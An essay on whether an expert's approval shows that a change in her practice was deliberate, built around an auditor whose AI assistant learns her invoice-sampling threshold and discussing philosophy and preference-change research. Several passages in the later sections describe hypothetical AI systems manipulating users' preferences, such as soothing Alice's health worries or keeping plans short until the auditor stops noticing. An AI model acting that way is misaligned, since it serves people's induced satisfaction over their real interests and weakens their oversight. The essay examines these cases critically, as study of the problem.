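# Does an expert's endorsement show that a change in their practice was deliberate?

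## A change in practice and the four histories that could lie behind it

An AI assistant that works with one expert for long enough can learn how that expert does the job. It builds a *learned model* of the expert's practice from their files, edits and corrections, and uses it to prepare the next piece of work as the expert would have. A problem arises when the expert begins to work differently. The expert may have found a better way, or a standard may have slipped, in which case an assistant that copies the change helps the standard slip further.

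One remedy is for the assistant to point out the change and ask the expert the *endorsement question*, "Do you endorse this?" If the expert says yes, the assistant updates the learned model, and if not, it keeps to the old standard. The procedure takes little effort and leaves the expert in charge. Whether it works depends on what an answer proves, and work in philosophy and psychology that predates such assistants bears on this. Philosophers have asked what it is to approve of one's own motives and how people come to act against their better judgement. Psychologists have studied how well people know why they did something and how readily they come to approve of what they have already done.

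Suppose an auditor starts working with an assistant that drafts her sampling plans, the lists of items to pull from a client's books. The assistant logs which lines she keeps, which she strikes out and which documents she opens. At first she traces every invoice above 5,000 euros back to its source document, the contract or delivery note that shows the purchase happened. Fourteen months later she traces only those above 20,000. The log shows the threshold rising, and at least four histories could have produced that change.

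In one history, she reviewed three years of error data and found that invoices between 5,000 and 20,000 euros had turned up almost nothing that mattered. She moved the threshold so that she could spend the hours on large contracts. If those invoices had turned up more problems that mattered, she would have left it where it was. This is *deliberate revision*, a change that the expert noticed, adopted for a reason bearing on the work, and would have dropped if the reason had failed.

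In another history, she never changed her mind. She thinks 5,000 is the right threshold, and she thought so every evening she stopped at 20,000 with a filing deadline the next morning. Philosophers call this *akrasia*, acting against what one judges best at the time.

Or the deadline changed her opinion first, and then her conduct. With the pile in front of her at nine in the evening, she found herself thinking that small invoices are hardly worth anyone's time, and she acted on the thought. Because temptation had already changed her judgement, she was not acting against it. The philosopher Richard Holton puts this kind of *judgement shift* at the centre of his account of temptation. It can feel much like changing one's mind for a reason.

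Or the change may have been gradual, with no moment she could point to. She skipped a 6,000-euro invoice from a supplier she knew, then a few at 8,000. The assistant drafts each plan from what she did before, so its plans changed too. If asked today, she might well say her threshold is 5,000.

The deadline histories and the slow slide are all cases of *erosion*, a change away from the expert's standard that was not caused by any reason bearing on the work. Erosion that the expert is not aware of, as in the slow slide, is *unnoticed drift*.

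The condition about dropping the change rules out reasons that had no effect on the decision. Suppose the auditor did pull the error data, but had already settled on 20,000 and would have kept that figure whatever the data showed. Her reason may be a good one, but it made no difference to what she did, so the change is still erosion.

### Deliberate, approved of, good

"Erosion" describes how the change came about, though it sounds like a judgment of the work. It is easy to confuse whether the change was deliberate at the time, whether the auditor approves of it now, and whether the audit does its job.

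Auditing guidance gives no figure that settles whether a threshold is good enough. Massimo Laudato, a technical adviser at the accountants' body ACCA, describes the auditor's aim as reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, a high but not absolute level of assurance. ICPAK's *Audit Evidence*, guidance from the Kenyan accountants' institute, allows a team to sample the evidence rather than examine all of it. So a threshold of 20,000 may be sound for a client with large transactions and tight controls but negligent for a small firm whose purchases mostly fall below it.

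The three questions can have different answers. In the history where the auditor reviewed her data, she may have since come to regret her decision because a false invoice for 12,000 euros turned up in the spring. The change was still deliberate, but she no longer approves of it. Her review may also have been poor. If her error data came only from clients with strict purchasing controls, she decided carefully, but on evidence that did not fit her other clients, and their audits are worse as a result.

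In the slow slide, an auditor who is shown her own log may be surprised, think for a minute, and say that 20,000 is fine. She is then approving of a change she never made on purpose. She may also be right, in which case the work is good although nobody decided on it. An auditor's approval is also an unreliable sign of quality. One auditor can be content with a threshold that lets serious errors through, while another, who was drilled to use 5,000, can feel guilty about a higher one that any reviewer would pass.

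In some fields, the question of quality can be settled by checking an expert's answers against known correct ones, and the other two questions then matter less. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) presents a system that divides classification tasks between a model and a human expert whose accuracy changes over time. The paper cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and hands more cases to the model when they were not, and for that purpose the reason for the expert's decline hardly matters.

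The auditor has nothing comparable for her threshold. If she doesn't trace an invoice, there is no record of whether it was false, so raising the threshold also reduces the evidence that might show the new threshold is wrong.

### Why the log fits all four

Even if the assistant watches the log closely, it may not be able to tell the history from the shape of the change. A jump within one week suggests a decision, but it may also happen because a careless auditor reused a plan from a bigger client. A gradual slide suggests drift, but a careful auditor may be phasing in a new policy client by client.

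A general result also shows how little can be inferred from behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats a person's conduct as the result of a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, scores how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns those wants into conduct and contains all the person's skill, bias and weakness. The policy, π, is the full rule for what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person when p(R) = π. An observer who sees only π has to recover both p and R from it.

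Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it is given. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any hypothesis about what the person wants. Watching for longer does not help, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows π perfectly.

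Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual solution, preferring the simplest explanation, fails too. This part of their argument is not fully formal, because how simple a hypothesis is depends on the language used to write it down. Some of the simplest pairs are absurd, such as a person who wants nothing and acts as they do regardless, or one who wants only to do exactly what they do. Any sensible pair also has an opposite of about the same complexity. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π, so the same behaviour also fits a person who wants the exact opposite and acts against that want.

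The possible explanations in the auditor's case are more ordinary. Either she wants a threshold of 20,000 and applies it competently, or she wants one of 5,000 and fails to apply it whenever a deadline is near. To choose between these, the assistant needs an assumption about how people like her make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and no amount of observation can supply it. They add that people constantly make such assumptions about one another and often agree on them.

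So the log can still provide some evidence. If we assume that deadlines tempt auditors to cut corners, a threshold that dropped back to 5,000 in every quiet month would count against deliberate revision, since a policy adopted because of error data should have held in quiet months too. The theorem concerns what a person wants and how well she pursues it. It doesn't cover whether the auditor ever noticed the change, and the log doesn't record that either.

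### An experiment with kidneys

Researchers have met the same difficulty with real people. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, including the years of life to be gained, the number of child dependents and past violent crimes. Participants were meant to complete five sessions of 60 comparisons each, with up to three days between sessions. The findings cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of patients and features shuffled so that participants would not remember them.

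On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison between 6 and 20% of the time. They did so less often when nearly every feature favoured the same patient than when some features favoured one patient and some the other.

Accidental clicks are a poor explanation for the changed answers. In a smaller, earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), 82 participants had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window before moving on. They went back to change a choice in fewer than 2% of trials on the repeated comparisons, but on the controversial ones they departed from their own usual answer 12 to 14% of the time.

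Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in how people were deciding. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the models from different sessions agreed on 10,000 random comparisons, after allowing for agreement by chance. That gave them one measure of whether a person answered the repeated comparisons consistently and another of whether the person's apparent way of deciding held still. Splitting the sample at the median of each measure produced four groups:

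| | Way of deciding steady | Way of deciding shifting |
|---|---|---|
| Answers steady | 147 people | 49 people |
| Answers unsteady | 55 people | 153 people |

Among the 153 participants who were unsteady on both measures, the weight given to each feature varied greatly from session to session, which may have been little more than noise. The 55 who were unsteady only in their answers kept drawing on many features. In both groups with steady answers, the fitted models grew simpler over the sessions as participants relied more and more on the one feature that already mattered most to them. The auditor similarly ended up attending to less.

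Fatigue would produce this pattern. A tired person saves effort by looking only at the most important feature, and an AI system meant to follow that person's judgement should then disregard the later answers. Learning would also produce it. People often form their preferences while choosing, starting with a complicated rule and trimming it as they find out what they care about. In that case, the later answers are the considered ones and the AI system should follow them. The recorded choices fit both explanations. Keswani and colleagues conclude that data on choices, even over several sessions, do not show why a person changed, and they ask for "richer reasoning-based data".

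One of their minor findings is at most a hint that the simplification was not a conscious decision. The researchers asked participants who finished all five sessions to score how much each feature had influenced them. The gap between these scores and the fitted models was widest in the two groups that had simplified. The authors think this is probably because these people reported more features as relevant than they used. Someone who had knowingly simplified the rule ought to have reported only a few. But the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and it disappeared when participants ranked the features instead of scoring them.

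Collecting reasons is complicated by the fact that people may change their views while giving them. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews on the same subject in which some participants changed their view of whether a feature mattered while they were reasoning about it. Two of them changed their view of whether a patient's dependents mattered when the interviewer asked for their reasons.

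Unlike the auditor, the participants in the main experiment were laypeople considering hypothetical patients, and their changes took place over days. On average, about 92 hours passed between the start of the first session and the end of the third, and about 201 hours for those who completed all five. The auditor had fourteen months, a professional standard to depart from and real clients. Keswani and colleagues remark that one might expect larger changes over longer periods. *HorizonBench* (2026) includes a human dataset that covers more time, with seven surveys at two-week intervals and questions about which changes were temporary and which would last, but it tracks ratings of 52 fixed items rather than anyone's standard of work. We can therefore infer little about auditors from the size of the effects in the kidney study. But the ambiguity about why a practice changed still applies to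 them, since a professional who simplifies her practice over a year may also be tired or have learned something.

### The argument for asking

If the reasons for a change are missing from the data, the natural source for them is the person who made the change. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss how to sort changes in what people want. They observe that preferences change through adaptation to circumstances, drift, learning, reflection and acts of will. They warn that an AI system that simply serves a person's current preferences risks shifting or manipulating them, and it is not obvious how to tell legitimate changes from the rest.

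Reflection is a popular candidate for the mark. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make *reflective endorsement* one of their conditions on what an AI system may do. They assess the whole course of events by the preferences the person ends up with, and the condition fails if the person, looking back, would be too dissatisfied. They leave open how anyone should find that out. In the plainer sense that applies to the auditor, the term means approving of one's own motive or practice after stepping back to consider it.

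Kanwal and Tran's condition concerns approval alone. The case for the endorsement question needs approval to reveal where a change came from, which is a stronger claim. Step by step, it runs like this:

1. A change that an expert endorses on reflection is deliberate.
2. When the assistant asks, the expert reflects and answers sincerely.
3. The answer is accurate, both about the expert's attitude to the change and about the change's origin.

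Therefore a yes shows deliberate revision, and a no shows erosion.

The premise about reflection and deliberateness gets much of its appeal from a view made famous by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that a desire is fully a person's own when the person wants to be moved by it. "On reflection" has to mean more than the minute the drifting auditor spent with her log, or her case would refute the premise. The premise also supports only half of the conclusion. A "no" from the expert shows erosion only if the reverse is also true, that a change the expert does not endorse on reflection cannot have been deliberate.

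Under the premise about asking, an assistant can obtain reflective approval. Designers already build on similar ideas. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a method in which a language model leads users through a dialogue about their values, so that an AI system can learn from what they say. The paper cites earlier research in which people stated more stable preferences after being prompted to weigh trade-offs.

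The auditor's answer has to be accurate about both her attitude and how the change came about, because the conclusion is about the past. An answer accurate only about her attitude would establish whether she approves of the 20,000 threshold, but not whether an error review, a deadline or nothing in particular led her to adopt it.

The argument includes nothing about the quality of the work. An assistant that adopts the new threshold when the auditor answers yes is also assuming that her deliberate changes are good enough to copy. With or without that assumption, the argument predicts that she will answer yes if she raised the threshold because of her error data, and no if the cause was akrasia, a judgement shift or unnoticed drift.

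## Second-order desires and what it means to endorse a change

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt set out his view of what makes a desire a person's own. He said little there about how people come to have their desires, so the paper is weak support for the premise that a change endorsed on reflection is deliberate.

Frankfurt calls an ordinary desire to do or have something a *first-order desire*. The auditor's desires to be home by ten and to catch false invoices are both first-order. A *second-order desire* concerns which desires a person has or acts on. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew how the craving felt. He wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it.

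Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves a person to act. Someone who wants a particular desire to be their will has a *second-order volition*. The doctor has no such volition in favour of the craving, since he hopes it will never make him take the drug.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to stop. He wants to act on the desire to stop, but the craving is too strong for him. The wanton addict takes the drug without caring which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt calls any creature without second-order volitions a wanton, including animals and very young children. The willing addict is glad of his craving, and if it began to fade he would do what he could to get it back.

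An auditor who stops at 20,000 euros against her own judgement resembles the unwilling addict. She is tired, but she still wants to trace the 8,000-euro invoice and wishes she would act on that desire. An auditor whose threshold slid up slowly is closer to the wanton, but only in this one habit. She has views about many of her other motives but has never formed one about skipping more and more small invoices. Once she has seen the log and said that 20,000 is fine, she resembles the willing addict. The auditor who raised the threshold because of her error data looks the same from the outside, since she too is happy to skip small invoices and would object if someone made her return to the old threshold.

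The willing addict is a counterexample to the premise. He fully endorses his craving, yet he never adopted it for a reason. Frankfurt says that the desire moves him both because he is physically addicted and because he wants it to, and that either cause is sufficient by itself. He would therefore take the drug even without approving of it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains that the willing addict is responsible for taking the drug because he acts freely, but that he acts on a desire he wants to act on only by coincidence. Frankfurt calls such a match between a person's will and the will they want "not his own doing but only a happy chance", as quoted in the online summary *Frankfurt's Theory*. The drifting auditor's approval of her new threshold is a happy chance of this kind.

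Another part of Frankfurt's work complicates the condition that a deliberate reviser would have dropped the change if her reason had failed. In cases he described, as Greenspan recounts them, a person decides for "reasons of his own", but causes he knows nothing about would have had the same effect anyway. Suppose the auditor moved up to 20,000 in March because of the error data, but her firm was about to cut the audit budget in April, which would have forced the same change whatever the data showed. The data were still her reason for the change. To apply the test sensibly, we should set aside the budget cut and ask what she would have done in March if the data had come out differently.

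### Watson's objection

For Frankfurt, when a person's desires conflict, her second-order volitions settle which side she is on. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks what gives them this standing. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so adding one to a conflict "is just to increase the number of contenders". The auditor may want to be someone who cares about small invoices, and also someone who doesn't let work take up her evenings. Both desires are second-order, so their being second-order doesn't show which is really hers. She may not even care which one wins, in which case she is a wanton about her second-order desires.

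Frankfurt anticipated the difficulty in 1971. He wrote that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson argues that this reply is either lame, because refusing to consider a still higher-order desire would be arbitrary, or an admission that the commitment matters and the ranking of desires does not.

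Watson proposes separating valuing from wanting. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet without thinking that doing so has any value. A person's values, for Watson, are the principles and ends that they would say, when calm and not deceiving themselves, make for a good and defensible life. He adds that people deciding what to do usually begin by asking what is worth doing, rather than which of their desires they want to act on. They approve of the desire to do something for the same reasons they think it worth doing.

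To answer the endorsement question, the auditor would probably consider whether a 12,000-euro invoice is worth half an hour. If she decides it isn't, she will also approve of her inclination to skip it. Her approval shows what she thinks of mid-sized invoices now, but it is at best weak evidence of what she thought when the threshold began to rise.

An expert may also say no when asked whether they endorse a change they made deliberately. Watson describes people whose upbringing left them with attitudes that their own judgement does not support. Someone raised to think that divorce is always wrong may recoil from it even though they see no justification for staying married. Such attitudes are easy to mistake for values, because people express them in moral language and feel guilty when they act against them. An auditor drilled to use 5,000 could move to 20,000 on excellent evidence and still,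 out of guilt, tell the assistant that they don't endorse the change. The assistant would then treat a deliberate revision as erosion.

Often the change is in a belief. The auditor used to think that small invoices were risky, and now she doesn't. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), a paper on what makes an attitude someone's own, raises a doubt about extending Frankfurt's account to beliefs. It seems unpromising to hold that a belief is a person's own because they have a higher-order desire to hold it. If the auditor wants to believe that small invoices are harmless so she can get home earlier, that desire is a reason to distrust the belief.

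### Satisfaction, policies and Korsgaard's test

Frankfurt returned to the objection in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), where he compares committing oneself to a desire with checking a sum. Someone who has checked a sum and is confident that another check would give the same result can stop there without being arbitrary. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), he instead says that people are wholehearted about a desire when they are satisfied with it, meaning they have no inclination to change where they stand on it. This requires no further desire or act of approval, so the regress never starts.

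The political theorist Christian Rostbøll thinks this solution has a serious drawback, because a person who is satisfied with the harmony of all their desires comes very close to Frankfurt's own description of the wanton. Frankfurt has an answer, since he requires the satisfaction to come from the person's understanding of their own condition. This requirement matters for the slow slide, in which the auditor was content with her threshold for fourteen months because she hadn't noticed it move. If she is still content after an hour with the log, she may well be satisfied in Frankfurt's sense, but that satisfaction began during the hour.

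In the essays of *Structures of Agency* (2007), Michael Bratman argues that the authority lies in plans. Certain policies about what to count as a reason represent where a person stands, because they hold the person's life together over time. The auditor might have a policy of giving no weight to whether she knows a supplier when she chooses which invoices to trace. This policy shapes how she plans each audit, and she would appeal to it if a colleague suggested a shortcut, whereas a passing wish does neither. But people can also find themselves with a policy they never decided on. After a year of skipping small invoices, the auditor may be planning her hours around the habit and defending it to juniors, which would make it her policy however it began.

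Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) describes how people can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. On her Kantian view, they answer by asking whether they could adopt the principle behind the act as a law for themselves, in keeping with an identity they value, such as being a parent or an auditor. The principle includes both the act and its purpose, so the auditor would be testing her reason for skipping invoices as well as the cutoff. She could accept "skip invoices below 20,000 because they almost never contain errors that matter", but hardly "skip them when I'm tired".

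Korsgaard's test comes closer than the others to addressing why the auditor changed her practice, but it works only if the auditor tests the principle she actually acted on. If she tests a respectable principle instead, she will pass even if that principle had nothing to do with what she did at nine in the evening.

None of these philosophers was trying to establish when or why a practice began. Suppose the auditor always reads the contract before the invoice, a habit she picked up from her first manager without noticing. She has thought about it since and would not change it. Frankfurt could say that she is wholehearted about it, Watson that it fits her values, Bratman that it has become her policy, and Korsgaard that it survives reflection. The habit is as much her own as any practice could be, yet she never adopted it on purpose. Frankfurt says in *Three Concepts of Free Action* (1975)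 that if people identify with what moves them, how they came to do so makes no difference to their responsibility. A theory of responsibility may be able to set history aside, but an assistant trying to tell revision from erosion can't, because the two differ only in their history.

### Endorsing how the change came about

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman argues that whether a desire is autonomous depends partly on how it developed. On his account, a desire is autonomous only if the person did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. He also requires that the person's reflection be minimally rational and free of self-deception and disabling influences.

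It is hard to say whether the drifting auditor would have resisted, because that depends on how much of the process she considers. She might have accepted each step because it was small. If someone had shown her the whole path at the start, from 5,000 to 20,000 in fourteen months with no evidence to support it, she would probably have resisted. Christman's condition can detect gradual drift only if she considers the whole path.

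A change can meet Christman's condition without being deliberate. The expert's habit of reading the contract first formed without any decision of hers, but it easily meets the condition because she would have been glad to let it form if she had noticed.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) makes a distinction closer to the one an assistant needs, between adaptive preferences and character planning. People with adaptive preferences come to want only what they can get, like the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and concludes that they are sour. Elster thinks a causal process produces these preferences without the person's awareness, easing the frustration of wanting something out of reach. Character planning can end in the same contentment, but there people deliberately set out to reshape their own desires, as the Stoics advised.

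An auditor with too few hours to check small invoices may find one day that she no longer minds skipping them. Or she may decide that she can't go on feeling guilty about 6,000-euro invoices and train herself not to. The training is deliberate, but if she only wanted peace of mind, the higher threshold is still erosion, because her peace of mind has no bearing on whether the audit finds misstatements.

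Elster also suggests that a preference adapted to a lack of options should reverse when the options come back, while one learned from experience should last. The assistant could ask the auditor whether she would still stop at 20,000 if she had another forty hours. A return to 5,000 would be weak evidence that she had adapted to the shortage of hours, since an auditor who had deliberately raised the threshold to free up time for large contracts might also lower it once she had time for both. If she would stay at 20,000, she may have learned something or may just be used to it, since habits often outlast the pressure that started them.

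Christman and Elster both suggest a better question than "Do you endorse this?", which the auditor can answer by judging the threshold alone. If she is asked "Do you endorse how this came about?", she must also judge the fourteen months of drift, and she can approve of 20,000 while disliking the fact that nobody decided on it. She needs the log in front of her to answer, because she didn't notice the drift as it happened. Even a yes to this question doesn't prove that the change was deliberate, since she might say she is happy to have got there by feel. But that answer would reveal that she never made a decision, which a simple yes to the original question would have hidden.

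Approval that a person first gives when asked about a change that has already happened is *ratification*. Similarly, in law, a principal can ratify a contract that an agent signed without authority. The contract then binds her as if she had authorised it from the start, even though she had not. She must generally have known the material facts when she approved it. The auditor can likewise adopt the 20,000 threshold today if she knows what she is approving, but this does not make the fourteen months of drift deliberate.

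### The judge has changed too

Even when the auditor is asked the better question, she can only answer it as she is now. Watson observes that people can distance themselves from some of their values only by relying on other values. If her idea of a careful audit has changed over the past fourteen months, she will use the new idea to judge the change.

Kanwal and Tran build this feature into their formal condition of reflective endorsement. They write θ_t for a person's preferences at time t, and τ for the whole course of events up to a final time T, including the changes in the person's preferences along the way. A policy is acceptable only if

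D_refl(τ; θ_T) < ε_refl

Here D_refl is the person's dissatisfaction with τ, judged by their final preferences, θ_T. It is high if, with those preferences, they would prefer some readily available revision of events. The tolerance ε_refl is the highest value of D_refl allowed.

The history under review includes the auditor's original preferences, θ_0, but she doesn't use them to judge it. As her preferences shift to fit her new practice, she becomes less dissatisfied, whether or not the practice has improved. An auditor whose preferences have shifted completely therefore scores better than one who is halfway there and keeps enough of her old standard to be unhappy.

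Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on when one takes the final reading. They mention the alternative of requiring endorsement over a window of time, but say they chose a fixed endpoint for simplicity. Another of their conditions limits how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with a baseline such as minimal intervention. That could restrain an assistant whose drafts helped raise the threshold. It would not cover the effect of the deadlines, which would have raised the threshold even without an assistant.

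Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which of a person's preferences an AI system should serve when the person changes. They model a series of decisions during which the person's reward function can change. The reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) gives the value that the person in state of mind θ places on the system taking action a in situation s and arriving at s′. The auditor may value the same step differently today than she did fourteen months ago. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

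One of their examples is Bob, who becomes a conspiracy theorist if his AI system exposes him to conspiracy theories. Bob currently wants the system never to do this, even if he were to become a believer. Once he believes the theories, he wants it always to expose him to them, even if he were to stop believing, so no policy is best by both his current and his later preferences.

Most people will side with the original Bob, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. One such story replaces the conspiracy theories with a training course that a junior auditor thinks is pointless beforehand and is glad of afterwards. So the mathematical structure alone may not settle which preferences should count.

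Armstrong and Mindermann proved a different limit, that conduct alone does not reveal what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows every reward function and how each one replaces the last. Even then, what the system should aim at depends on a judgement about which reward function has authority. Kanwal and Tran reach the same conclusion about their own framework.

### The earlier self, the later self, or both

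Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks encouraging undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be much use. Three of the eight correspond to choices an assistant could make about the auditor.

The system could score every step by the reward function the person has at the end. Carroll and colleagues say that this gives the system "carte blanche" to influence people. They imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly content. An assistant trained on the auditor's eventual satisfaction with its sampling plans could have a similar incentive to keep the plans short until she stopped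 missing what they left out.

Siding with the earlier self means scoring every step by the reward function the person started with. The learned model would stay at 5,000 whatever the auditor found out. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns what its user, Charlie, wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It may keep encouraging those patterns even though he would later have come to question them. Serving the earlier self can also make the later one miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so his assistant steers him into that life, and he hates it.

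The remaining choice is to require both selves to agree. Carroll and colleagues call a policy π *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

EU_θ(π) is the total reward that the person in state θ would expect from π, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. So every self the person could become must consider π at least as good as doing nothing. Among the policies that qualify, the ParetoUD rule selects one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another.

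The weakness of requiring both the earlier and the later self to accept a plan is that doing nothing always qualifies, and when the two disagree enough, nothing else does. The auditor of fourteen months ago might object to a plan that traces invoices only down to 20,000, and the auditor of today might object to one that goes down to 5,000. Both might welcome a plan that stops at 20,000 but lists the untraced invoices below it and estimates how long tracing them would take.

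The main objection to requiring the earlier self's agreement is that it blocks real learning. People who learn often reach views they would once have rejected. If the auditor's earlier self can veto a change, the auditor can't move the threshold even in response to excellent error data.

Part of this objection disappears if the earlier self sees the evidence. The careful auditor wanted an audit that finds what matters both before and after her review, but she changed her belief about where the errors are. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief should generally not count as a change in the reward function, although they warn that separating the two is difficult and itself requires normative judgements. The earlier auditor would presumably have accepted 20,000 if someone had shown her the three years of error data, but not if all they could show her was fourteen months of deadlines.

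However, some learning can't be conveyed as data. A trainee may need to spend many afternoons on odd patterns in suppliers' invoices before she can see why they are worth the time, and no report would have convinced her beforehand. If she could change only in ways her untrained self would approve, she would never become an expert. An experienced auditor can also change her threshold because she has learned from long practice to recognise risky invoices.

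| What lies behind the higher threshold | Would the earlier self agree, if shown the available evidence? | Does the auditor agree today? | Do both agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She reviewed her error data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She reviewed her error data, but now regrets the change | Yes | No | No |
| She acted against her judgement under deadlines | No | No | No |
| It slid upwards unnoticed, and she is content with it | No | Yes | No |
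| She learned from practice which invoices are risky, and raised it for that reason | No | Yes | No |

Requiring agreement rules out both cases of erosion in the table, but it also rules out two deliberate revisions, the one she regrets and the one she couldn't have explained to her earlier self. The unnoticed slide and the skill learned from practice have the same answers in every column, so a rule based only on which selves approve can't distinguish them.

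Carroll and colleagues note that the reward functions in their framework can't directly evaluate the change from one reward function to another. They suggest that allowing such evaluations might help to capture which influences are legitimate. Asking the auditor whether she endorses how her threshold changed is a request for this kind of evaluation.

### What a yes can commit the expert to

An answer can matter for what happens next even if it proves little about the past. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran distinguishes reporting an attitude from avowing it. A woman can report her own belief as an observer would, from evidence about how she behaves. But if someone asks whether she thinks it will rain, she normally makes up her mind by looking at the sky, not by looking for evidence about herself.

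This helps explain why asking an expert whether she endorses her current practice is a poor way to find out how it came about. An auditor who says that 20,000 is the right threshold has been thinking about invoices and the risk of error. She can do that sincerely and well without trying to remember how the threshold rose.

Victoria McGeer argues, in work including *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority* (2008), that people have authority about their own minds partly because they live up to what they have said. Someone who announces that she has given up working at weekends commits herself to making it true, and her family can reasonably complain if they find her at her desk on Sunday.

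If the auditor endorses the 20,000 threshold, the assistant and her colleagues can hold her to it. If the log later shows that she stopped at 30,000, the assistant can point to a standard she has stated, which it could not have done while the threshold was only a habit. Rejecting the threshold commits her too, because her colleagues may wonder whether she meant it if she keeps stopping at 20,000 for another six months.

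She can also commit to the change while being wrong about how it happened. Suppose she says yes and explains that she raised the threshold after reviewing the error data, when she never reviewed any. She has still committed herself to the new threshold and given a reason for it that she can check. If she pulls the three years of data now and finds serious errors in invoices between 5,000 and 20,000 euros, by her own reasoning she must lower the threshold again.

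## Akrasia, and judgement that shifts under temptation

Asking an auditor whether she endorses a change in her practice works well if she never changed her mind. Suppose she thinks she should trace every invoice above 5,000 euros, but on deadline evenings she traces only those above 20,000. If the assistant shows her the log and asks whether she endorses the higher threshold, she will say no if she is candid. The assistant then keeps drafting plans with the 5,000 threshold, as she would want.

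*How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (Davidson, 1970) sets out why akrasia is hard to explain. On Davidson's definition, someone acts akratically if she intentionally does one thing while believing that she could do another and judging that the other would be better, all things considered. Two principles that he finds hard to give up seem to rule this out. The first is that if a person judges one act better than another, she wants to do it more. The second is that if she wants to do it more and believes she is free to do either, she will do that one if she does either intentionally. By these principles, an auditor who thinks it better to trace the 8,000-euro invoice than to go home would trace it, yet she goes home.

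Davidson solves this by distinguishing two judgements. A judgement about what is better "all things considered" is conditional, because it concerns what a body of reasons supports. It resembles the judgement that rain is likely given a falling barometer, which doesn't settle whether it will rain. The judgement that goes with acting is the unconditional one that this action is better. The auditor can hold that everything she knows favours tracing the invoice and still conclude, unconditionally, that going home is better. She doesn't contradict herself, but she breaks what Davidson calls the principle of continence, a rule of rationality that requires people to do what all their available reasons, taken together, support. Her tiredness is a reason to go home, but she has no reason to let it outweigh the rest.

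If Davidson is right, even her answer could depend on when she is asked. The next morning, with the log on her screen, she would probably weigh all her reasons and say no. At nine in the evening, with her coat on, she might instead report the judgement she was acting on.

### Breaking a resolution

Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, distinguishes akrasia from weakness of will, which philosophers have traditionally treated as the same thing. He imagines a man who accepts every argument for giving up meat but cheerfully admits that he has never intended to and never will. The man is akratic, but Holton doubts that we would call him weak-willed. We would use that term for someone who repeatedly vows to give up meat but keeps giving in to steak.

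The second man has broken a *resolution*, which for Holton is an intention meant to withstand desires the person expects to have later. Holton says a person is weak-willed when they unreasonably revise a resolution in response to the desires it was meant to defeat. The revision must be unreasonable because sticking to a resolution can also be foolish. Someone might resolve to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and find after one day that the thirst is far worse than expected. Holton thinks that carrying on would be mere stubbornness.

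An auditor who believes in the 5,000 threshold but has never resolved to keep to it is like the cheerful meat-eater. Another auditor may have resolved in January to trace every item above 5,000, even in filing week, because she knew what filing week would be like. If she traces only items above 20,000 in March, she may be weak-willed as well as akratic.

She may also be weak-willed without being akratic. Holton describes three ways in which a strong desire can defeat a person's resolution. It can overwhelm her judgement, so that she acts against it. It can make her act so quickly that she never forms a judgement. Or it can corrupt her judgement, so that she does what she then thinks best, though she would not have thought so when calm. Holton calls this last case judgement shift, and argues in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) that it is what normally happens when people give in to ordinary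 temptation.

### How temptation changes a judgement

Holton's main evidence comes from experiments by the psychologists Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller. They ran three studies with 158 third-graders, aged about eight or nine, who could have a less preferred reward at once or wait for the one they liked better. In the first study, after ten minutes of waiting with the preferred reward in front of them, the children valued it less than they had at the start. In the second, this happened only if a child had valued the two rewards almost equally to begin with. In the third, children waited the shortest time in the conditions that had produced the largest drop in value.

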